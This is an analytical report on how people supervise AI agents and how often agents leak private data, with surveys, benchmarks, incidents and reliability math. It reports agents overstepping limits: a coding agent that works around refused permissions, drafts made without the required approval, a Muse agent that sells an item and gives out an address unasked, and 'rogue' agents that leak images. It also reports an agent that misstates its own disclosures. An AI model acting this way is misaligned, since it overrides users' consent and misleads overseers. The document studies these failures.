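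Interviews and surveys can reveal what users were thinking, which usage records rarely do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

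The answers depend on the question, since 70.1% also said they pay close attention to permissions. The true share of careful readers may be lower than either figure, because people tend to overrate their diligence. One interviewee described approving everything and "just cross[ing] my fingers". Another said they would not read anything with three hours left before a deadline.

Yet many of the same practitioners said that some permissions were out of the question:

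| Permission | Share who would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full administrative control of the computer | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that agent users treat personal information differently from other things an agent could harm. Far more users ruled out email access than ruled out deletion, even though deletion can destroy months of work. It also suggests that people can be strict about what they connect to an agent but lax about what they approve afterwards.

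The practitioners' answers may simply follow from the break-even rule. A coding agent has little use for a programmer's personal email, so v is close to zero and even a tiny chance of a leak is too high. Deleting old files, by contrast, is often part of the job. Maya's agent is useless without access to her email, so she has a reason to accept a risk that the practitioners could avoid without giving anything up. Salerno and colleagues could test this by offering practitioners a valuable task that requires their email, such as finding every unpaid invoice. If most still refused, the low value of access would not explain their answers.

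Some who said "never" may also have objected to the developer receiving their data, rather than to the chance of a leak.

The practitioners may also be cautious about the wrong actions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only permissions, and 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. This makes sense for preventing damage, because an agent can't ruin a file by reading it. But an agent that can read a private file and send messages could leak it, even if the user examines every request to write.

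Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user objected to, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. In a log, this user would appear to have rejected some actions and tolerated the rest.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

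To see what happens when supervision fails, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Someone suffered confirmed harm in 158 of them, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had caused harm.

Missing or inadequate user review contributed to the failures in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action (some reports fit both descriptions). One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The researchers assigned several causes to many of the reports, and they blamed the software that runs the agent's commands (218 reports)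 and the AI model (168) more often than user review.

The 80 reports alone don't show that auto-approve is dangerous. They make up 28% of the total, and Claude Code users auto-approved in roughly 20% to 40% of sessions. If that range holds for the other products in the study, auto-approve appears in the reports about as often as it would if it made no difference. The comparison is rough, because the researchers counted auto-approve only where they judged that it had contributed, and because people may use it for longer tasks. Measuring the danger would require the number of harmful actions per thousand tasks of the same kind, with and without auto-approve.

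The reports suggest that users sometimes overestimate how well they can undo an agent's work. In 40% of cases where the outcome was known, users permanently lost something, such as personal files without a backup or code they hadn't saved to the project's history. The share among all mishaps is probably lower, since people are less likely to post about a file they restored in a minute.

Leaks of passwords, access keys and other secrets made up 17% of the cases in which someone had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. The rest involved overwritten or deleted files. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but in 8% of the cases with information on whether they noticed, the person affected never found out, typically because an agent had silently passed login credentials to an attacker. Security researchers reported those cases.

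### Browsing, shopping and email

Very little comparable data exists for agents that browse, shop or handle email for ordinary consumers. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. It examined who used the agent, how much and for what. The research firm eMarketer reports that productivity, learning and research made up 57% of agent requests and shopping 10%. The study did not examine how closely people supervised the agent, such as whether they checked a shopping basket before it paid.

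Comet's users could not have left many approval records. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet carries on by itself once a user has started it, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Someone who used both would seem more tolerant of failure in Comet's records, even if their attitude was the same. Their decision to use Comet at all would be better evidence of their tolerance, provided that they knew about this difference.

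Even a setting the user chose may not control what the agent does. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), researchers connected Anthropic's Claude chatbot to a test email account and required approval for creating drafts. Claude created a draft without asking, and did so again when they repeated the test. A draft does no harm until somebody sends it, but the fact that Claude created one did not mean the user had consented.

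New users may not know that they are supposed to supervise. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, a 2025 study of people trying two general-purpose agents, Operator and Manus, reports that many were unsure what role to play while the agent worked. None of the participants had used an agent before. If one of them sat back and watched, that would not show that they trusted the agent.

### People who never appear in the logs

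Coders' habits may not generalize to the public, because coders can test an agent's work by running it, often understand the commands they approve, and may work in an environment that limits the damage an agent can do. A person whose agent handles her bank account and correspondence has none of these advantages, so she might reasonably supervise it more closely, or she might supervise it less because she doesn't know what to look for.

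Few consumers use coding agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Among people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. Most nonusers probably had no need for Codex, so they can't all be counted as refusing the risk. Some may have avoided it because they feared what an agent would do with their files, but usage data can't distinguish the two groups.

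Usage logs leave out people who decline to use an agent, which could make users look far more tolerant of failure than the public. Suppose 100 people consider an email agent, 90 decline because they think it might leak, and the other 10 install it and turn on auto-approve. The logs would cover only those 10, so every user would appear happy to let the agent run unsupervised. People who quit after a failure also drop out of the averages.

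## How often agents leak, and how that compares with everyday risks

People who refuse to use an email agent because it might leak could be avoiding a serious risk or a negligible one. In recent tests, agents mishandled sensitive data in a large share of tasks. But those tests were designed to expose agents to secrets, so the results can't establish how often agents leak in ordinary use, or whether that risk is smaller than ones people already live with, such as identity theft.

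### Routine tasks with secrets nearby

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Nobody attacked the agents or tried to trick them with hidden instructions. The 12 tasks included welcoming new employees, booking a flight and writing public help pages from customer support records. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The meeting notes included a point that only colleagues were supposed to read, which was that the agent's own side might sue the other company.

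The institutes tested three large models, labeled A, B and C. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each model, for 720 runs across both institutes. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against a list of yes-or-no criteria. These covered both correctness, such as whether the agent scheduled the meeting for the right time, and safety, such as whether it kept the possible lawsuit out of emails to the other company. The table combines both institutes' results, excluding runs that hit a length limit or gave the grader nothing to assess.

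| Model | Runs that met every correctness criterion | Runs that met every safety criterion | Runs that met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C | 52% | 45% | 22% |

Overall, 42% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. Not all of these failures were leaks, because an agent could also fail by, for example, inviting the wrong person to a meeting. Most of the secrets belonged to a company or its customers rather than to the user.

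The institutes scored correctness and safety separately. With a single score, an incompetent agent could look safe because it never sent the email that might have leaked something, and a careless agent could look good because it finished the job. The institutes also left a safety criterion out of an agent's safety score if the agent never reached the relevant step. In another task, a pushy customer asking about a delayed laptop wanted to know the supplier's identity and prices. In every one of Singapore's runs, models A and C met all the correctness criteria but failed at least one safety criterion.

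An agent's own account of what it disclosed can also be wrong. In a refund task, one agent reasoned correctly that it must not reveal the internal warnings on a customer's account. It then included them in its message to the customer and recorded that it hadn't revealed them. So Maya can't rely on asking her agent whether it has leaked anything.

Ten runs per task can reveal common leaks but not rare ones. Model B met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs of the tasks it designed. An agent that failed 5% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 60 runs, so Model B's true failure rate could be close to 5%. The institutes would have needed about 30,000 runs without a leak to show with the same confidence that an agent leaks less than once in 10,000 tasks, which is Maya's break-even rate.

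### Tasks selected because an agent leaked

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a larger test with named models, gave 12 agents 936 tasks involving applications such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that lets the model use tools. The test was based on contextual integrity, so what counted as a leak depended on the recipient as well as the information. In one example, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra unnecessarily sends the hiring manager details from a background check.

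The researchers ran every task five times with each agent. For some of the agents, the table shows the share of tasks in which each leaked protected information on the first run and the share in which it did so at least once in five runs.

| Model and framework | Leaked on first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
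| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All of these agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so the lower leak rates weren't simply due to agents doing less. Leak rates also depended on the framework. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. Maya therefore couldn't tell from a leak rate for "Claude Opus 5" what to expect from a particular product built on it.

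Leaks seem to depend heavily on the task. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had a 32.5% chance of leaking on every run of every task, it would have leaked at least once in five runs in 1 − 0.675^5, or 86%, of the tasks. It did so in only 46%, so it must have leaked repeatedly in some tasks and rarely or never in others. If Maya's requests resemble the tasks in which it leaks, her risk could be far above the average, and a good record on other kinds of message would not reassure her much.

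The leak rate also depended on the type of information. Averaged over the 12 agents, it was 84.7% for personal preferences and 76.5% for booking details, but 29.4% for social security numbers and 17.1% for credit card information. The overall rate therefore overstates the harm, since many of the leaks involved details like a seat preference. Still, the pattern isn't entirely reassuring, because Maya can cancel a card if its number leaks, but she can't make her landlord forget what they learn about her private life.

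Agents shared by several people can also reveal one user's information to another, for example through a common memory. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, July 2026) tested for this and found that better system design helped, but even state-of-the-art models did not reliably identify who was allowed to see what.

### Why a test rate isn't a rate in use

Guo and colleagues made their tasks difficult in two ways. They had a model rewrite the instructions so that agents would be more likely to leak private information, even though the instructions didn't ask for it. Some instructions, for example, asked for a message that the recipient could understand without other documents, which encourages an agent to include too much. They then tested every task on an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only those in which it leaked.

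Suppose an agent leaks in 100 out of 100,000 ordinary tasks, and researchers build a benchmark from those 100. A second agent that leaks in 33 of them scores 33%. If it leaks in none of the other tasks, its leak rate across the original 100,000 is about 1 in 3,000. The same score could mean a rate of 1 in 30 or 1 in 300,000, depending on how many tasks the researchers had discarded.

Selecting tasks this way could also affect how agents rank, because an agent that shares the weaknesses of the one used for selection will tend to do worse than an agent with different weaknesses. Still, comparisons between agents are probably more useful than the leak rates. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) recommends using its benchmark of computer-use agents for such comparisons, and warns that its leak rates are not estimates of harm to real users.

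A user can turn a benchmark rate into an estimate for herself if she knows how often she gives her agent tasks like those in the test. Suppose Maya's agent leaks in 32.5% of such tasks and never in any others. It would reach her break-even rate of 1 in 10,000 if one message in 3,250 resembled a benchmark task. At 20 messages a day, that is only about two a year, so an agent can handle almost all of her email safely and still leak too often. This calculation assumes that every leak costs $20,000, as leaking the journal page would. If most leaks revealed only a seat preference, she could tolerate many more.

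Neither the institutes nor Guo and colleagues compared the agents with people doing the same tasks. People leak too, as participants did in Zhang and colleagues' email experiment. For a fair comparison, researchers could collect real messages that people wrote themselves and ones their agents wrote for them, then have the people mark anything they hadn't meant the recipient to learn. They would need a very large number of messages to measure a leak rate near 1 in 10,000.

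### A home address and 6,800 links

Two incidents in autumn 2026 involved Muse, an agent that Meta released in the United States on September 8. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer, arranged a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb and the buyer later made up, and Meta contacted Robb about what had gone wrong.

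This was partly a leak and partly overreach. A buyer coming to collect a keyboard needs an address, so Robb might well have given this buyer the same information himself. But he hadn't agreed to the sale or the time, and he didn't know anyone was coming. A benchmark that checked only whether a buyer may know the seller's address could miss these problems.

The other incident resulted from the way Muse created links to shared conversations. Anyone with a link could open the conversation, and the links contained random codes to stop strangers from guessing them. According to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026), Muse put these codes in the domain name, the part of a web address that browsers look up to find the right server. Some companies keep searchable records of these lookups, which the security firm Claroc used to find more than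 6,800 links.

Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were unremarkable, but they also included a small-business owner's loan application and a property investor's mortgage amounts and income. Claroc reported the problem to Meta on October 8, and Meta later paused the sharing feature while it reviewed the report. It may be that no one was harmed, since Claroc found no evidence of misuse and didn't ask the users whom they had meant to share the pages with.

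These users had chosen to share their conversations, though presumably not with everyone who could search the records. The agent didn't decide to reveal anything, so a test of its judgement about what to put in an email would not have found this fault. A leak of this kind is therefore possible even when the measured leak rate per message is low.

### Whether people stopped using Muse

Published estimates don't show people abandoning Muse after these incidents. 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Worldwide downloads averaged about 510,000 a day in the 30 days before early December, up from 260,000 in the first 30 days after launch. The share of new users still using the app a week after installing it rose from 30% on September 20 to 45% on December 4.

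However, the rise in downloads came from abroad. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Muse reached that number within 40 days of its launch, an average of about 255,000 US downloads a day. By early December, about 70% of downloads came from other countries, leaving roughly 150,000 a day in the United States, about 40% fewer. The leaks could have contributed to this fall, but so could fading excitement about the launch.

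The improvement in retention is also weak evidence that users didn't mind the leaks. Meta may have improved the app, and later users may have had more reason to install it than people who were just curious in September. Many users may never have heard of either incident. Those who had could have kept Muse but stopped letting it arrange sales. More than half of Blackbox survey respondents said they would restrict an agent after a costly mistake. A better test would record what each user allowed Muse to do before and after the news, and compare users who had read about the leaks with similar users who hadn't.

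Advertising could also easily have brought in new users to replace any who left because of a leak. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in early and mid-October, up from 23% in September.

### Images that users gave to ChatGPT

An agent can also expose the data of people who never delegated anything to it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users online, 53 of them according to Oreskovic (2026) in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*. The agents seem to have been OpenAI's own, rather than assistants working for those users. OpenAI declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people (The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*), so outsiders can't judge how much harm the leak did.

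Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI paused training and said its review would take months. The pause was not a response to the images alone, because OpenAI's agents had also interfered with other organisations' systems. Usage figures would reveal little about how the affected people reacted, because even if all of those people had left, the loss would not have been noticeable among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

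For Maya, this is closer to a company data breach than to a mistake by her agent. She could reduce the risk by giving the company less data, but not by reviewing her outgoing messages.

### How little the news can reveal

Only a few leaks by agents have received much publicity, but agents could still be leaking at Maya's limit, or well above it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week within weeks of its launch. If each of them used it for ten actions a week, and it leaked once in 10,000 actions, it would leak 3,000 times a week. Hardly any of those leaks would bring a stranger to someone's door, and many of the affected users would never find out.

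Journalists also favour dramatic cases and people with an audience. Robb told his followers what had happened, and his posts spread widely. When an agent sends a payslip to the wrong colleague, the user probably just apologises and the mistake goes unreported.

### Everyday risks to data and money

Identity theft is much better documented. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 23.9 million people, or about 9% of US residents aged 16 or over, were victims in 2021. Most cases involved the misuse of an existing credit card or bank account, which the bureau counts as identity theft. Losses totaled $16.4 billion, an average of about $690 per victim, although about four in ten victims lost nothing.

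Breaches at companies affect even more people. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit, counted more than a billion breach notices in 2024, or several per US resident. A few very large breaches accounted for most of them. A notice means a company exposed someone's data, whether or not anyone misused it.

Misdirected email is the closest everyday counterpart to Maya's leak, but it is harder to measure. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, regularly lists it among the most common incidents that organisations report. These reports don't include private individuals' mistakes, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many emails went to the right person.

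The table compares these risks with the global rate of road deaths mentioned earlier, 17.4 per 100,000 people a year.

| Risk | Yearly risk per person | Average loss | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft, including card fraud (US, 2021) | About 1 in 11 | About $690 | The bank or card company for most card fraud, otherwise often the victim |
| Company data breach (US, 2024) | Several notices per resident | | The people whose data the company exposed |
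| Misdirected personal email | | | The sender or the person the email is about |
| Death on the road (worldwide) | About 1 in 5,700 | A life | The person killed and their family |
| Leak by one's own AI agent | | | The user or the person the information is about |

There are no reliable figures for the empty cells, including the two that matter most to Maya: how often an agent leaks its user's data in a year, and how often people do the same by hand. The claim that everyday risks are larger than the risk of an agent leak is therefore untested. We can still calculate how reliable an agent would have to be for the claim to be true.

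If Maya's agent takes 20 actions a day and leaks about once in 77,000 actions, she has a 9% chance of at least one leak a year, the same as the risk of identity theft. At her break-even rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 52%, so a rate that sounds strict would still make a leak much more likely than identity theft.

The gap is wider in money. A 9% chance of losing $690 to identity theft is an expected loss of about $62 a year, compared with $14,600 for leaks at Maya's break-even rate. For her agent's leaks to cost her no more than identity theft costs the average person, it could leak only about once in 2.4 million actions. She could want that level of safety without dreading leaks, but she doesn't have to insist on it, because at the break-even rate the agent's help is worth as much to her as the leaks cost, while identity theft brings her no benefit.

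### What the comparison leaves out

Reimbursement makes card fraud much easier to tolerate than its frequency suggests. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and many banks charge nothing. For debit cards, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the lost card within two business days, but can rise to $500 or more after that. Someone who loses $690 to a thief and gets $640 back has lost $50 and some time. By the break-even rule, that person can tolerate nearly 14 times as many thefts as someone who gets nothing back, if the lost time matters little to them.

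Cardholders as a group still pay for fraud through fees and prices, but each of them trades a large, unpredictable loss for a small, regular one. Maya has no such arrangement for her journal, so how much card fraud people tolerate is a poor guide to how many leaks they would accept.

People also find out about card fraud more easily than about agent leaks. A strange payment appears on a statement, and a bank may call before the customer notices it. Laws in many places require companies to tell people about serious breaches. Maya may get no such warning when her agent leaks something. Official surveys of identity theft miss victims who never discover it, and a survey of agent leaks would probably miss a larger share of them.

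One fault in an agent can affect many people at once, as the Muse links did, while a mistyped address affects one email. A year with few leaks is therefore less reassuring for an agent than for a large group of people writing their own email. The group's many small mistakes produce a fairly steady yearly rate. An agent might leak nothing for two years and then expose thousands of users after one bad update, so an average taken from those two years would be far too low.

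These risks also differ in how much choice people have. Maya can't avoid company breaches by being careful, because employers, hospitals and shops hold her data whether or not she trusts them. Nobody asked her to accept a 9% chance of identity theft either, but she can refuse to use an agent, so living with the risk of identity theft doesn't mean she should accept the risk of an agent leaking her data.

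A user who installs an agent adds the risk of an agent leak to her existing risk of identity theft, which the agent may also increase. If the agent emails her passport number to a stranger who opens an account in her name, official statistics will count the result as identity theft. The everyday figures could therefore include some of the damage done by agents, making agents look safer by comparison.

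## Setting reliability targets and designing products

Maya's tolerance for leaks, "almost never", is too vague to test. To turn it into a reliability target, a developer needs a rate that engineers can measure and enough trials to show that the agent meets it. Showing this for leaks takes so many trials that the product's design matters as much as the testing.

### From a yearly limit to a test

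Suppose Maya would accept a 1% chance of a leak each year, and her agent takes 7,300 actions a year that could leak something. If leaks are independent, the highest acceptable leak rate p is given by

1 − (1 − p)^7,300 = 0.01

The answer is about 1.4 in a million, or one leak in 726,000 actions. This is about 73 times as strict as her break-even rate of 1 in 10,000.

Testers can use the *rule of three* to work out how many trials they need. An agent with leak rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of no leaks in n independent trials. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n trials without a leak, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show that a rate is below 1.4 in a million, they need about 2.2 million clean trials, as many actions as Maya's agent would take in 300 years.

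An agent that only just meets the target will probably fail this test, since it has a 5% chance of completing 2.2 million trials without a leak. To pass about three times in four, an agent has to leak at one-tenth of the rate the target allows. If the testers decide in advance to allow one leak, they need about 3.4 million trials for the same confidence.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running the same 1,000 tasks 2,200 times each would reveal little about other tasks, because agents tend to leak repeatedly in some tasks and never in others. If the graders miss half the leaks, the testers need twice as many trials. A model update can make old results obsolete.

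A popular agent with a million users, each generating 20 actions a day, could supply the 2.2 million actions in under three hours. But the developer would have to find out which of those actions were leaks. That could mean reading users' mail, and users may never notice the leaks themselves.

Testers need far fewer trials if they test only the messages that could leak private material. If only one in 100 of Maya's messages involves such material and the others can't leak anything, she sends 73 risky messages a year. Her 1% yearly limit then allows a leak in about one risky message in 7,300, which testers can check with 22,000 leak-free trials. This works only if testers know which messages are risky. A message that looks harmless to them could still reveal something to a recipient who knows Maya.

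### Why leaks need their own target

Maya can tell much more easily whether her agent gets too many dates wrong. The table uses the break-even rule and assumes, as before, that each task is worth $2 to her and that she spends nothing on supervision.

| Failure | Loss | Highest acceptable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | $10 | 1 in 5 | 15 |
| Bad hotel booking | $500 | 1 in 250 | 750 |
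| Leaked journal page | $20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A single reliability target for all failures would serve the user badly. A target strict enough for leaks would rule out a useful agent because it gets dates wrong, while one loose enough to allow those errors would also permit a leak every day.

Average success rates have the same problem. Suppose two agents each complete 99.9% of tasks correctly, but one fails only by getting dates wrong and the other only by leaking journal pages. The first agent's failures cost Maya an average of one cent per task, and the second's cost her $20 per task.

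Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends measuring how often agents break rules separately from how much harm they do. It also points out that two models with equal accuracy can fail in different patterns. Users can work around a model that always fails at the same identifiable tasks by not giving it those tasks, but they can't do this with a model that fails at different tasks each time.

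The submission draws on Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but left safety out of it, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They calculated safety separately as

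safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

where a violation means breaking a rule such as one against exposing personal data. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one.

This score can still hide the difference that matters to Maya. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1%. If each minor violation costs her $10 and each serious one $20,000, the first agent costs her an average of 40 cents per task and the second $200. The scale counts a serious violation as four times as bad as a minor one, but for Maya it is 2,000 times as bad. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing a separate rate for each kind of violation.

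The customer service test is also too small to detect rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of its 26 tasks five times under normal conditions. Even if those 130 runs were independent and contained no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 2.3%.

The reliability target should also depend on whether someone checks the agent's work. The Princeton University submission argues that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone. It predicts that agents acting alone in areas such as critical infrastructure will need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%, which engineers call three to five "nines". If Maya's agent avoided leaks at these rates, three nines would mean about seven leaks a year, and five nines would mean a 7% yearly chance of at least one. Her 1% limit is stricter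 than either.

Other industries set targets by the severity of the failure. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours, so flight tests alone can't show that it meets this target. Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of each way a reactor could fail and combine the results.

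An agent's developer could do something similar. Suppose one message in 100 puts a private page within the agent's reach, the agent wrongly includes the page in one of every 1,000 such messages, and a filter misses one in ten of those mistakes. Multiplying these rates gives one leak per million messages. Testers could check each rate with a few thousand trials or fewer. But the multiplication is valid only if the filter catches the agent's actual mistakes as often as it caught mistakes in testing. If the agent and the filter use similar models, both may fail to recognise the same secret.

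### Lowering the risk or the loss

A developer can also make an agent acceptable by changing the other quantities in the break-even rule. The most direct way is to limit which data the agent can read, because it can't leak what it can't read. If Maya blocks access to her journal and the worst remaining leak would cost her $200, her limit becomes 1 in 100, but the agent can no longer write up her therapy notes.

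Users can't be relied on to choose these limits well. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant could share with tools for travel, banking and other purposes. When a request included data the task didn't need, participants agreed to share that data about 78% of the time if they believed it was necessary, and 38% if they recognised it wasn't. Only 3% of participants never shared more than the task required. An agent should therefore start with very little access and have to justify each addition. The study didn't measure leaks, so it can't show how much this would lower the leak rate in everyday use.

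Undo buttons and reimbursement reduce the loss from an agent's mistake. Both were popular in the Consumer Reports survey, but no one has tested whether people would accept a higher failure rate in return. For leaks, a delay before sending could help more than an undo button if Maya checks the waiting messages and recognises the leak.

Reimbursement could cover part of the harm from a leak. Suppose $15,000 of Maya's $20,000 loss is financial, for example because she has to move out of her flat, and the rest is shame that money can't repair. If the developer promises to pay the $15,000, her limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500. At a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the promise would cost the developer an average of $1.50 per message, which is a strong incentive to prevent leaks. But Maya can claim only for leaks she discovers and can prove.

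### Publishing the leak rate

In Erlei and colleagues' shopping experiment, people seemed less willing to risk a leak when its probability was ambiguous. Publishing a leak rate reduces that ambiguity. However, the known probability in the experiment was 30%, and nobody has shown that people respond the same way to a rate such as 1 in 10,000.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report for Rethink Priorities, suggests US retirement plans as a model. Providers of these plans have to show how each investment performed over one, five and ten years, next to a market benchmark and in a form that makes comparison easy. An agent's developer could similarly publish how many times per million messages the agent leaks each kind of information. The most useful benchmark would be how often people leak the same things when they write their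 own email, but that figure doesn't exist yet.

An outside auditor should check the leak rate, since the developer profits from a low one and users may not believe the developer's own figure. The rate should also appear without a click, because many people in Svirsky's experiment avoided privacy information that was free and one click away. Publishing the rate could make an agent less popular if it is higher than users had guessed. That would be a reason to publish it, because those users had accepted a larger risk than they realized.

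### Asking before the agent acts

The students who used OpenClaw wanted a preview before it sent an email. It makes sense to reserve previews for actions that are irreversible or visible to other people, because users tire of giving approval when agents ask about everything.

There is less evidence that fewer previews make people better at catching leaks. Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands more often early in a session than after 50 prompts, which suggests that fewer previews might help. But in Zhang and colleagues' chat experiment, showing people only the flagged messages didn't make them better at removing private details.

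Users could also avoid repeated questions by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks they had assigned. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

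One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions the assistant could take without asking. It allowed eight and left ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. People in the third group first set four rules, choosing whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act when it came to spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

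| | User approves each action | AI model decides when to ask | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval, after adjustment for differences between the actions and their order (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI model's approach, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time when the time spent writing the rules was included.

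Yan randomly assigned the first 94 participants to the three groups, then recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. The first 94 provide a fairer comparison, although only 16 of them wrote rules. In this initial sample, the rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than step-by-step approval (interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits don't explain the result.

### Why the rules protected so little

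Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. Participants couldn't know what the assistant would request, so wanting to decide case by case was understandable.

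People who reviewed every action also decided case by case, yet they blocked more overreach, so postponing decisions can't be the whole explanation. The main difference is that rule writers approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, while people who reviewed every action approved 40%. Part of this gap may arise because the strictest rule writers had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But even counting the actions that "never" blocked, 60% of all overreach went ahead among rule writers, compared with 40% under step-by-step approval.

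Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already protected themselves. They may have taken an approval prompt as a sign that their rule was working, and paid less attention to the action the assistant proposed. An experimenter could test this by having everyone approve or reject each action, but asking half of them to first write rules that have no effect. If the rule writers approved more overreach, that would show that writing rules itself makes people less careful.

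Some approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and if a user is glad of the call, it isn't overreach in the usual sense. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day began, participants had said whether an assistant should ever take certain actions. Their own "ask first" rules later produced 56 prompts for actions they had marked "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked too quickly. No real money or messages were at stake, so they had little reason to be careful.

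Yan suggests showing people examples of the decisions "ask first" would send back to them, and offering narrower rules based on their choices, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient. For Maya, a rule about journal text leaving her computer would be better than one about "private information" in general, because she could set it to "never" without stopping the agent from doing its work. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, but this would be more valuable before an irreversible one, since Maya can fix a reversible mistake afterwards. The study tested none of these ideas.

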